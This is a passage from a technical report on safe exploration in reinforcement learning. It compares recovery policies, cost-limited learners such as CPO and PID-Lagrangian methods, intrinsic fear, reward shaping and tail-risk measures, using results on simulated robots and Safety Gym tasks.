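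Five critics each predict 25 *quantiles* of the return, the values that split its possible outcomes into equally likely bands. The agent averages the worst tenth of these predictions, so it acts on a pessimistic estimate of the recovery time.

Recovery time alone can be misleading near the point where recovery becomes impossible. The true recovery time jumps from a finite number of steps to infinity at that point, but a neural network's output changes smoothly, so an unrecoverable state can look recoverable. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues therefore added critics that predict how close the machine will come to a limit while the safety policy is acting. If the pessimistic prediction comes within a set margin of the limit, the safety policy takes over even if the estimated recovery time is short.

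The agent uses two thresholds to switch control between the learner and the safety policy. In the main pole-balancing test, the safety policy took over when it would need more than 70 steps to reach the calm region. It gave control back only when the estimate for the learner's proposed action was below 30 steps. The gap between the thresholds keeps control from switching at every step.

### No mistakes with one safety policy, more than 25 with another

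The researchers trained four safety policies for pole balancing and used each in three learning runs of 500,000 steps. A failure meant the pole leaned too far or the cart left its track. The runs had between 0 and 27 failures. One policy had none in any of its three runs, while the worst had more than 25. The drone had at most seven failures in a million steps, and none in some runs.

An ordinary learner made far more mistakes, but it had no protection, so these tests don't show whether the method is safer than other protected learners. On the pole task, the ordinary learner reached about 98% of its goals, compared with about 70% for the protected one. Some goals lay near the ends of the track, where the safety policy kept pulling the cart away.

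With the 70 and 30 thresholds, every mistake in pole balancing happened under the safety policy, which had taken over too late. In a typical case, the critics' estimates differed widely just before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using this disagreement as another trigger for switching, and continuing to train the safety policy during exploration.

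The switching rule may add to the delay. While the learner is in control, the rule checks an estimate of how long the safety policy would need if it took over now. Unlike Recovery RL, it doesn't check the action the learner is about to take, so the learner can take a bad action before the estimate rises.

Switching to the safety policy earlier prevented the mistakes. With both thresholds at 30, no run had any mistakes, but the cart reached few of its goals. It reached more goals with both at 70, but made many mistakes. The latest safe time to switch also depends on the safety policy, since one of the four never failed at thresholds that were too late for the others. On the drone, setting both thresholds to 10 steps worked better than setting them to 20 and 10, so the best rule for one machine may not suit another.

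### SafeExplorer's widening safe region

SafeExplorer, the method of Daneshmand and colleagues, has a simpler risk function, which is the robot's distance from standing upright. For the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot that they simulated, the distance is

D = √((z − 0.3)² + roll² + pitch²)

where z is the height of the body in metres, and roll and pitch are its tilt in radians. The learner acts while D is at most d, and a fixed recovery policy takes over when D is larger.

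The radius d grows steadily during training, so the learner has little room to make mistakes at first and gets more as it improves. On the Go1, d starts at 0.05 and ends at about 0.2. With the body at its normal height, the recovery policy therefore takes over at a tilt of about 3 degrees at first and about 11 degrees at the end. A tilt counts as a fall only above 60 degrees.

This risk function can't learn from failures and doesn't require any. The designer supplies the distance and the final radius, and the recovery policy is trained separately on a task where the robot only has to stand.

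### Learning when another controller chose the action

SafeExplorer modifies *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. PPO makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected and less likely if it led to a worse one. This works only if the policy being trained chose the actions.

Mixed control introduces a bias when the learner records the recovery policy's actions as its own. Suppose a leaning robot can step left or right, and both are equally good. If the learner picks each half the time, lucky results raise both probabilities and the effects cancel out. But if the recovery policy always steps left, the learner records good results only for left steps, so it will favour left even though stepping right is just as good.

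A common correction weights each recorded action by the learner's probability density for that action, divided by the density of the controller that chose it. If a recovery policy always chooses the same action in a given state, the weight is undefined because there is no probability density to divide by. Daneshmand and colleagues also tried a randomised recovery policy, for which the weights are defined, but the variance of the weighted gradient was up to about 10¹³ times that of their own gradient.

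Their solution is to leave the recovery steps out of the sum:

gradient = average of [R × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)], summed over steps inside the safe region

Here R is the return of the whole episode, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the learner's probability of choosing action aₜ in state sₜ, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the learner's parameters. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the learner's choices, the recovery policy's choices and the environment's responses. Only the probabilities of the learner's choices depend on its parameters, so the other two drop out of the gradient. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this *masked gradient* is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the two controllers' combined return.

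They also describe Recovery RL's relabelling as biased when it is used with PPO, but this is too strong for their own setup. The state alone decides when the recovery policy takes over, so the action the learner proposes during a takeover has no effect, and its contributions to the gradient cancel out on average. Relabelling therefore adds noise but not bias, apart from the approximations PPO makes anyway.

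Even with masking, the learner has an incentive to avoid takeovers. The robot earns no reward in training while the recovery policy acts, so a takeover delays all later reward. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, recoveries lasted 159 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delay of that length reduces the value of later reward to about a fifth. SafeExplorer calculates this reduction directly instead of leaving the critic to estimate it.

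The masked gradient excludes steps outside the safe region, so the learner can't use it to learn how to act there. SafeExplorer therefore adds imitation. When the recovery policy brings the robot back to the safe region, SafeExplorer trains the learner to make the same actions more likely in the same states. It ignores recoveries that end in a fall.

### Falls on three simulated robots

Daneshmand and colleagues trained each method ten times with different random seeds. Runs lasted 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million on the Go1. The table gives the average number of falls over all of training, excluding falls involved in building the recovery policies.

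| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Ant falls | Ant reward | Go1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 259 | 17,458 |
| PPO with recovery and relabelling | 1,298 | 51,987 | 76 | 1,753 |
| PPO with recovery, relabelling and a penalty | 1,135 | 55,202 | 70 | 5,410 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 1,153 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 1,530 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 2,698 | 830 |

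SafeExplorer had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than standard PPO, and its final reward was at least as high. The method in the second row takes only the relabelling from Recovery RL. It uses SafeExplorer's distance and recovery policy and has no safety critic, so its poor results on Ant do not test Recovery RL as a whole.

The remaining falls would be a problem on real robots. At the simulated control speeds, SafeExplorer's Go1 fell about once every three minutes over 44 hours, and Ant about once every eight minutes over 111 hours. HalfCheetah fell about once every seven hours.

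Many of these falls came after the robot had learned the task. Averaged over the middle half of runs, Ant had fallen 24 times when it reached the researchers' success threshold, and the Go1 had fallen 154 times. Stopping training at that point would avoid most of the falls in the table. The widening safe region probably contributed to the later falls, because it makes the recovery policy take over later.

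### Comparison with cost-limited learners

CPO (constrained policy optimisation) and PPO-Lagrangian had no recovery policy and learned under a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. On HalfCheetah, they fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer, so the recovery policy was not necessary to keep falls rare there. SafeExplorer earned a higher average reward, at 3,855 compared with 2,768 for CPO and 2,743 for PPO-Lagrangian. However, PPO-Lagrangian fell only about once before reaching a modest reward of 2,400, while SafeExplorer fell about eight times.

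On Ant, CPO and SafeExplorer had similar numbers of falls, but SafeExplorer earned more than twice the reward. The largest difference in safety was on the Go1, where CPO fell more often than standard PPO and earned about a tenth of PPO's reward. Neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian met its cost limit on the two harder robots. By the end of training on Ant, CPO was falling in about 10% of episodes and PPO-Lagrangian in about 33%.

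SafeExplorer also used a designer-specified set of safe states, which these learners did not have. Daneshmand and colleagues tested whether this mattered by giving the cost-limited learners the same safe region, with a cost of 1 for every step outside it and a limit of 5 per episode. On Ant, both learners met the limit, yet CPO fell at least 11,119 times and PPO-Lagrangian at least 8,384 times. Specifying the safe region was not enough to prevent falls without a controller to bring the robot back to it.

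### Imitation mattered most on the hardest robot

On Ant, a recovery policy with the masked gradient and the calculated recovery values but no imitation had 35,481 falls, almost as many as standard PPO. Adding imitation of successful recoveries reduced this to 866. A softer form of imitation, which weighted recovery attempts by how much they improved the robot's situation instead of discarding the failed ones, resulted in 11,745 falls.

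The masked gradient had a clearer effect on the other two robots, HalfCheetah and the Go1. A version that kept the recovery steps in the gradient earned more reward than SafeExplorer on both, but it fell 11 times as often on HalfCheetah and 3.4 times as often on the Go1. That version also lacked imitation, so masking alone does not explain the whole difference.

### When the recovery policy should take over

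A small safe region prevents falls by keeping the robot from learning. When Daneshmand and colleagues held Ant's radius at a quarter of its usual maximum, the robot fell four times but earned a reward of 990. Ant gets 1 point per step for staying upright, and episodes last 1,000 steps, so it would earn about as much by standing still. It fell 8,233 times at half the maximum and 25,700 times at the full maximum. No fixed radius came close to the widening region's combination of 866 falls and a reward of 2,698.

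The widening region was not the best choice on every robot. On the Go1, a fixed radius at half the maximum gave about the same reward with 390 falls, compared with 830 for the widening region. But the designer would have to find that radius first, and testing other radii would cause additional falls.

The distance also has to rise before every kind of fall. Daneshmand and colleagues found this on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. Their first distance measure added height and tilt without rescaling them. A walker that collapsed straight down never got further than about 0.55 from upright, and the radius soon grew past that. In these runs, 61% of the falls happened in episodes where the recovery policy never took over. The researchers then rescaled height and tilt so that either kind of fall happened at a distance of about 1.

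With the rescaled distance and a tight radius, the walker fell 9,634 times, compared with 37,954 for standard PPO, but its reward was 25% lower. Doubling the radius setting increased falls to 17,722, and doubling it again increased them to 29,984.

The Go1's distance has a similar gap. The robot's normal body height is 0.30 metres, and it counts as fallen below 0.22. Once the radius passes 0.08, about a fifth of the way through training, a robot that sinks without tilting can fall before the recovery policy takes over. Most falls probably involve some tilt, but rescaling the distance could make this trigger more reliable too.

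### A weak recovery policy can be worse than none

On Ant, 8.7% of takeovers ended in a fall, compared with 0.2% on HalfCheetah and at most 3% on the Go1. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute Ant's higher rate to training its recovery policy with a penalty for strong movements, which Ant sometimes needs to regain its balance.

The success rate also depends on the learner. Ant's recovery policy was replayed from the states in which it had taken over during two training runs, one with SafeExplorer and one without imitation. The same policy prevented a fall in 91% of cases from the first run but only 70% from the second. With imitation, the learner left the safe region less than half as often and got into states that were easier to recover from. A recovery rate measured with one learner may therefore be too optimistic for another.

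A weak recovery policy can do badly in Walker2d. The researchers tested three recovery policies in states from which an unassisted walker nearly always falls, then used each in training with the same trigger.

| Recovery policy | Falls in training | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents 97% of falls in the test | 9,634 | 636 |
| None (standard PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
| Prevents 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
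| Prevents 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

A recovery policy that saved the walker 72% of the time tripled the number of falls. With a tight trigger, it took over whenever the walker left a small region around upright, including in many states from which the learner might have recovered by itself. The learner also had little chance to improve, as the rewards show. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing how often a recovery policy saves the robot before the learner starts training. This test was a better guide than the reward the recovery policy had earned in its own training. Three recovery policies on one robot are too few to say where between 72% and 97% the benefit begins.

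### Can the agent manage without it?

Throughout a separate set of ten runs per robot, Daneshmand and colleagues regularly switched off the recovery policy for a few episodes to see how well the learner performed without it. The table shows the results near the end of training.

| Robot | Reward with recovery | Reward without it | Steps under recovery | Falls per episode without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
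| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Ant | 2,906 | 2,912 | 0% | 0.12 |
| Go1 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 4.8% | 0.39 |

HalfCheetah and Ant performed as well without the recovery policy as with it. By the time it was removed, the safe region had grown so large that the policy hardly ever took over, so the learner had already been acting almost entirely without it. Ant still fell in about one in eight episodes.

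The recovery policy prevented most of the Go1's falls in training, but the robot continued to depend on it. With the policy switched off, the Go1 lost 11% of its reward and fell in about four episodes out of ten. In another test with frozen policies and no exploration noise, the Go1 trained with SafeExplorer fell 912 times, only 18% less often than one trained with standard PPO.

Walker2d depended on its recovery policy even more. Its reward dropped from 636 to 260 when the recovery policy was removed, while a walker trained without one from the start earned 861. The tight trigger made training safer but also kept the learner from practising in the states it would have to handle alone.

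Recovery RL prepares its task policy even less for acting alone. With relabelling, the task policy learns from what happens when it proposes a dangerous action and the recovery policy steps in. If the result is good, training does not discourage the task policy from proposing that action again. Thananjeyan and colleagues evaluate the two policies together, and Daneshmand and colleagues also intend the recovery policy to stay active after training.

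## Do penalties and cost limits make exploration safer?

A penalty or cost limit changes which actions the agent learns to choose. It doesn't block any of them, as safety critics, teachers and recovery policies can, so safety during training depends on how soon the agent learns to avoid dangerous actions. In a 2019 comparison on 18 simulated tasks, the most cautious penalty or cost-limit methods cut unsafe events during training to about a quarter of an ordinary learner's, but on the hardest robot they learned almost nothing of the task.

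### A fixed price for failure

The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount P from the reward whenever the agent fails:

new reward = reward − P × failure

Here failure is 1 if the agent has just entered an error state and 0 otherwise. Suppose P = 10, and the helicopter can make a cautious manoeuvre with a 10% chance of crashing or a bold one with a 30% chance. Before the penalty, the bold one earns 5 more reward on average, even counting the flights cut short by crashes. Its extra 20 percentage points of failure probability add 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the expected penalty, so its average total is still 3 higher and the agent learns to prefer it. The agent would prefer the cautious manoeuvre only if P were above 25.

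P is the penalty for a crash, and the agent will still crash when the reward for doing so outweighs P. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, share Geibel and Wysotzki's objection that the designer can't tell in advance how safe a given penalty will make the agent. Even a penalty that makes the final policy safe doesn't limit failures during training.

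Small changes in the size of a penalty can matter a great deal. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot ran freely and incurred huge total penalties. With a penalty of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still covers a wide range, using penalties of 1 and 1,000 for its two comparison agents.

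### When a crash ends the episode

A crash usually ends the episode, which affects the agent's incentives even without a penalty. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays in the air. With a discount factor of 0.99, future reward is worth up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The agent loses all of that if it crashes, and a penalty of 10 adds little to the loss.

If the agent instead loses 1 at every step, it loses about 100 in total by flying on, but only the penalty of 10 by crashing immediately. It does better by crashing unless the penalty P is above 100 or it can learn to fly much better.

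The helicopter task has this problem because its reward is never above zero. The teacher in García and Fernández's experiments scored −78,036 per flight, or about −13 per step. At γ = 0.99, continuing to fly at that rate gives a discounted return of about −1,300. An agent with the teacher's skill would therefore prefer to crash immediately unless the crash penalty were larger than about 1,300.

Some recent methods deliberately use the loss of future reward. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses constraints as terminations, a method in which each violation has a probability δ of forfeiting all later reward, with a higher δ for more severe violations. This barely changes the learning algorithm, which multiplies each reward by 1 − δ and uses δ in place of the usual end-of-episode signal. *Stochastic Decision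 Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, 2026) similarly shortens the agent's horizon after a violation instead of counting the violation against a budget.

Negative rewards also cause a problem here. Suppose a robot earns 1 for progress but loses 4 for jerky movement, for a total of −3. If it also violates a constraint with δ = 0.5, the total shrinks to −1.5, so the violation halves its loss. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes this incentive and removes it by making every reward term non-negative. The robot gets a bounded bonus for smooth movement instead of a penalty for jerky movement, so a violation can only lower its return.

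### Intrinsic fear

An agent that has learned to avoid a failure can forget what leads to it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, using deep Q-networks, which estimate the return of each available action with a neural network. Once failures become rare, such a network, like a safety critic, trains almost entirely on safe steps. The agent then gradually returns to unsafe actions and fails again, however large the penalty was.

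Their remedy is a second network, the danger model, which predicts whether the agent is about to fail. When the agent fails, it stores the last few states before the failure in a danger memory. The number of states it stores is called the *fear radius*. Earlier states, and states from safe stretches, go into a safe memory. Every training batch draws half its examples from each memory, so the model keeps training on old failures even when new ones become rare.

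The danger model's output F, between 0 and 1, supplies the penalty. When the agent moves to state s′, it updates its estimate towards

reward + best estimated return from s′ − λ · F(s′)

where λ, the *fear factor*, sets the size of the penalty. The agent therefore pays for entering a dangerous state even if it gets out again.

Lipton and colleagues built a game called Adventure Seeker to show the problem. A player on a hill steps left or right, earns more the higher it stands, and falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary agent quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it started always walking uphill and fell off again. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs.

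The right radius depends on how early the agent has to react. In pole balancing, a radius of 5 worked in some training runs and failed in others, because five steps before a fall is already too late to save the pole. The researchers used 20 instead. In the successful runs, the danger model often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which suggests that a gradual warning helped the agent more than a sudden one.

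The results on three Atari video games were mixed. In Asteroids, the fearful agent lost fewer lives and scored higher than an ordinary agent. In Freeway, the ordinary agent never scored a point in the time allowed, while the fearful one learned quickly. In Seaquest, the fearful agent scored higher but lost lives about as often as the ordinary one. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent found that losing lives led to higher scores, which can leave the failure rate unchanged despite a penalty.

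Replaying past failures more often did not help an ordinary agent, so the warning zone around each failure seems to matter. All these agents chose among a few fixed actions, so the experiments don't show how well intrinsic fear works when a robot has to set several motors continuously.

The penalty covers states that are only close to failure, so it can also make the agent avoid a good policy. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, the average reward falls by at most λε. In Adventure Seeker, λ is 40, so this limit is informative only if ε is below 2.5%.

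### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. For safety, the designer could give dangerous states low potentials, so that the agent loses reward when it moves towards danger and regains it when it moves away.

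Suppose γ = 1 and the potential is 0 in level flight, −4 at a tilt of 20 degrees and −8 at 28 degrees. A helicopter that tilts to 20 degrees and then to 28 loses 4 at each step. If it levels out again, it gains 8, so the total is zero.

The total is also zero if the helicopter crashes, because the theorem requires the final state of an undiscounted episode to have a potential of 0. The agent therefore regains the 8 points when the helicopter tips over from 28 degrees. If the designer instead gives the crash a potential of −20, the agent loses 20 points overall. This is a fixed penalty for failure, and it can change the best policy.

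With discounting, the shaping terms over a whole episode still cancel except for the potential of the starting state. Achiam and colleagues note in an appendix that shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same constant. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so if the best policy without shaping crashes in 5% of flights, it will still be the best policy with shaping.

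Shaping can change how the agent learns. Without it, an agent has to crash several times before the bad result affects its estimates for earlier states. With it, the agent receives a penalty as soon as it starts to tilt, which could prevent some crashes early in training. A badly chosen potential could also cause extra crashes by drawing the agent towards danger.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, any other kind of added reward could make a worse policy look best. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 example, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. With a potential-based reward, the agent would have lost the added reward as it rode away from the goal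 on each circle.

To make the trained policy crash less often, a designer therefore needs something that changes the ranking of policies, such as a penalty or a cost limit.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

A cost limit replaces the choice of P with a choice of how much cost is acceptable. The usual method learns to maximise

V(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

where V is the expected return, C the expected cost and d the limit. The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is the price of one unit of cost, and the algorithm changes it after each update of the policy:

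new λ = old λ + K · (measured cost − d), or 0 if that is negative

If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 75 and K is 0.01, λ rises by 0.5. It keeps rising as long as the cost is above 25, so the designer doesn't have to find the right value of λ by hand.

But if the penalty weight λ starts at 0, it rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the proofs showing this method works require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Many policies may therefore exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

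The same rule makes the cost swing up and down. λ grows as long as the cost is too high, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. The large penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit. λ falls until the cost rises back to the limit, and by then it is too small to stop the cost from overshooting again. Stooke and colleagues saw swings or a slow recovery from overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. In these tasks, a simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards.

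Starting with a high λ avoids the initial violations but can hold back learning. Achiam and colleagues started one agent with λ = 1,000, which kept it within the limit but could substantially reduce its return. They add that this protection may not last, because λ falls while the agent behaves safely, and the agent may then learn a new behavior that needs a higher λ. Their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its cost limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose sharply.

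### Correcting the price earlier

Engineers know this kind of swing from thermostats and other controllers that react only to accumulated error. A standard remedy is a *PID controller*, which also reacts to the present error and to how fast it is changing. Stooke and colleagues used one to set λ:

λ = K_P · (cost − d) + K_I · (accumulated excess) + K_D · (latest rise in cost)

If the result is negative, λ is 0. The accumulated excess also can't go below 0. The last term counts only increases in cost, so it never slows a decrease.

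The last term can raise the penalty weight λ before the agent exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has just risen from 15 to 20, and there is no accumulated excess. With K_P = 0.1 and K_D = 0.5, λ is 0.1 × (−5) + 0.5 × 5 = 2, whereas the ordinary rule would leave it at 0.

Stooke and colleagues added up the amounts by which the cost exceeded the limit at each update throughout training. Adding the K_P term reduced this sum over a wide range of settings on all four tasks for which they report it. On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the K_D term removed the overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

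Making the ordinary rule faster can also stop the swings, but with a K_I of 0.1, λ jumped between extremes from one update to the next and the agent earned less reward. The PID version kept λ steadier, so the agent could keep learning the task.

*Saute RL* (2022) reports less favourable results for PID control. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the average cost per episode in the training data was 13.72 with PID control and 16.65 with the ordinary multiplier. But in the worst 1% of episodes, the cost was at least 83 with PID control and at least 64 with the ordinary multiplier. Across its tasks, the paper found no significant difference between the two methods, even after extensive tuning. It used a K_P of 0.1 on the car task, while Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 and 1 for their main results, which may explain part of the disagreement.

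### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to stop violations before they happen. Instead of adjusting a price after each update, it looks for an update whose predicted cost is within the limit:

maximise the predicted gain in return, subject to

- current cost + predicted change in cost ≤ d
- average KL divergence from the old policy ≤ δ

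The second condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, where the predictions are most reliable. The algorithm calculates the multipliers from scratch at each update, so they carry over no error from earlier updates. If no small update can meet the limit, the algorithm ignores reward and only reduces cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update exceeds d by at most √(2δ) · γ · m/(1 − γ)², where m here measures changes in cost. This limit has the same form as the last term of the limit on failure probability that Bharadhwaj and colleagues later proved, and is just as loose with the same settings.

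CPO also adds a safety margin. A learned model predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. CPO counts that probability as extra cost, so the agent starts to incur cost before it reaches the unsafe state.

In tests with a moving point, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, CPO kept the cost close to the limit. Training with an ordinary multiplier usually met the limit by the end but often overshot or overcorrected along the way. Most of the plotted costs include the safety margin, since that is what the method controls. In a separate test without the margin, CPO slightly exceeded the true limit.

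### The Safety Gym comparison

In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested CPO on harder tasks and got a different result. They compared it with two standard learners, PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, on which CPO builds), with Lagrange multipliers added. The 18 Safety Gym tasks combined three robots, three jobs and two densities of hazards, with a new layout in every episode. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. An unsafe step did not end the episode, so the experiment measured cost rather than failures as this report defines them.

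The table gives each result as a fraction of PPO's, averaged over the tasks and three random seeds. Doggo, the four-legged robot, is the hardest of the three robots to control.

| Method | Return | Excess cost at the end | Cost during training | Doggo return | Doggo cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
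| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The Lagrangian methods incurred far less cost during training than CPO and ended close to the cost limit. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to errors in its predictions, which matter more on harder tasks. They also left out CPO's learned safety margin, so their version was less cautious than the original.

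The Lagrangian methods' low cost is less impressive on Doggo, where they earned almost no reward, because a robot that hardly gets anywhere meets few hazards. With the simple point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return and incurred 27% of PPO's cost during training, so the agent had learned to avoid hazards while doing a good part of the task.

### Other counts from training

The conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues had fewer failures in training than a fixed-penalty agent or CPO, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to both baselines. The fixed penalty was 10 in every task, so we don't know how a well-chosen penalty would have performed. CPO was designed for a cost that the agent can observe at every step, but here it received a signal only after the agent had failed.

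Saute RL shows that a penalty can work much better if the agent knows how much of its budget is left. Its method adds the remaining budget to the state and, in theory, makes the reward minus infinity once the agent has exceeded the budget. On the car task, its average cost in the training data was 0.22, compared with 16.75 for CPO and 19.88 for an unconstrained learner. Its reward was slightly lower, at 2.81 compared with 2.91 and 2.96. Part of the gap in cost arises because Saute RL is designed to keep almost every episode within budget, while CPO limits only the average cost. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded difference in potential, which makes it possible to prove limits on both lost reward and violations.

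Results from 2026 still show a trade-off between fast learning and low cost. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks, but it exceeded the cost limit by more than any other method on seven of the eight. Results also depend on the robot, as Daneshmand and colleagues showed with CPO on HalfCheetah and the Go1.

The early violations happen partly because most of these learners discard old experience after each update. Ray and colleagues write that such agents "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". They suggest giving agents a memory or a model of the environment, and intrinsic fear's danger memory is one example.

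### The case for penalties and limits

These methods need only a signal that records unsafe events, which is much easier for a designer to provide than a teacher or a recovery policy. A new robot may not have a controller that is safe enough to take over, and Daneshmand and colleagues' experiments with Walker2d showed that a weak recovery policy can triple the number of falls. The learned policy also includes the restriction, so the robot doesn't need another controller after training.

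Some violations are also tolerable. Violations in the *SB-TRPO* (2025) tasks include touching a hazard, leaving a safe area and exceeding a speed limit. A robot that drives slightly too fast for a few seconds may suffer only extra wear, and banning all such steps could keep it from learning at all. For violations like this, a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode is easy to understand, and exceeding it early in training may be acceptable.

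Ray and colleagues add that, past a certain point, more caution usually brings no real safety benefit. A cost limit reflects this because the agent is free to pursue reward once it is within the limit, whereas a fixed penalty still reduces the agent's reward for every remaining unit of cost. Ray and colleagues also expect a cost function to transfer between tasks more easily than a reward function, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

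## Do measures of the worst outcomes prevent failures that averages allow?

A cost limit of 25 per episode applies to the average, so an agent can meet it and still have some episodes with very high costs. Suppose policy A has a cost of 20 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 150 in the tenth. Their average costs are 20 and 15, so both meet the limit and B looks safer. Over the worst tenth of episodes, however, A still averages 20 while B averages 150.

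A limit on the worst outcomes would allow A and rule out B. In experiments, such limits have made bad episodes less severe, but they have often reduced reward a lot. A stricter limit on the average has sometimes worked as well, and when the failure is a single crash, the two kinds of limit are equivalent.

### Three ways to measure the tail

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the cost that all but a chosen fraction α of episodes stay within. If C is the total cost of an episode,

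VaR = the smallest number η for which P(C > η) ≤ α

For policy B with α = 0.1, the value at risk is 0, because only a tenth of the episodes cost more than 0. If 11% of the episodes were bad, it would be 150. Value at risk depends on how often the cost exceeds a level, but not on how far the cost exceeds it, so B's value at risk would still be 0 if each of its bad episodes cost 15,000.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes:

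CVaR = (1/α) · ∫ q(u) du, from u = 1 − α to u = 1

Here q(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. The average of the ten highest costs in 100 episodes is an estimate of CVaR over the worst tenth.

*Entropic risk* has no cut-off between ordinary and bad episodes. It uses an exponential to give high costs more weight:

entropic risk = (1/β) · log(average of e^(βC))

Entropic risk is close to the average cost when β is near 0 and approaches the highest possible cost as β grows. The right β depends on the units of cost, so choosing it is harder than choosing a fraction of episodes.

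| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 | 15 |
| Value at risk, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Value at risk, α = 0.05 | 20 | 150 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 20 | 30 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 20 | 150 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 20 | 30 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 20 | 127 |

### A crash either happens or it doesn't

Now suppose that the only cost is 1 for a crash, and that the helicopter crashes with probability p. If p is below α, the worst fraction α of flights contains all the crashes, and the other flights in it cost 0. The average over that fraction is therefore

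CVaR = p/α

With α = 0.1, a 3% chance of crashing gives a CVaR of 0.3. Limiting CVaR to 0.05 limits that chance to 0.5%, or one crash in 200 flights. A designer could get the same result by limiting the average cost to 0.005.

When the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, value-at-risk and entropic risk also depend only on the failure probability p. A value-at-risk limit below 1 requires p ≤ α, and entropic risk becomes (1/β) · log(1 + p(e^β − 1)), which rises with p. Both measures therefore add nothing to safety critics or the weighted criterion of Geibel and Wysotzki, which already use failure probability.

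CVaR can be less informative than the average early in training. Once p reaches α, every episode in the worst fraction is a crash, so CVaR stays at 1 however much higher p is. If the helicopter's crash rate falls from 90% to 20%, its CVaR over the worst tenth of flights does not change.

An exponential criterion applied to failures also leads back to failure probability. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) assign each step the logarithm of its probability of staying safe. Their criterion then equals the long-run value of

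(1/n) · log(probability of no failure in n steps)

This is the logarithm of the survival rate λ that Jang and colleagues' critic estimates. Lin and colleagues tested the method on a small grid and on a driving task reduced to 170 states, with 100 training runs each. With exploration switched off, the final policies had no chance of failing within 60 decisions. However, the agent could choose a "shield" action that blocked unsafe moves, so it only had to learn to use the shield. The researchers did not count failures during training.

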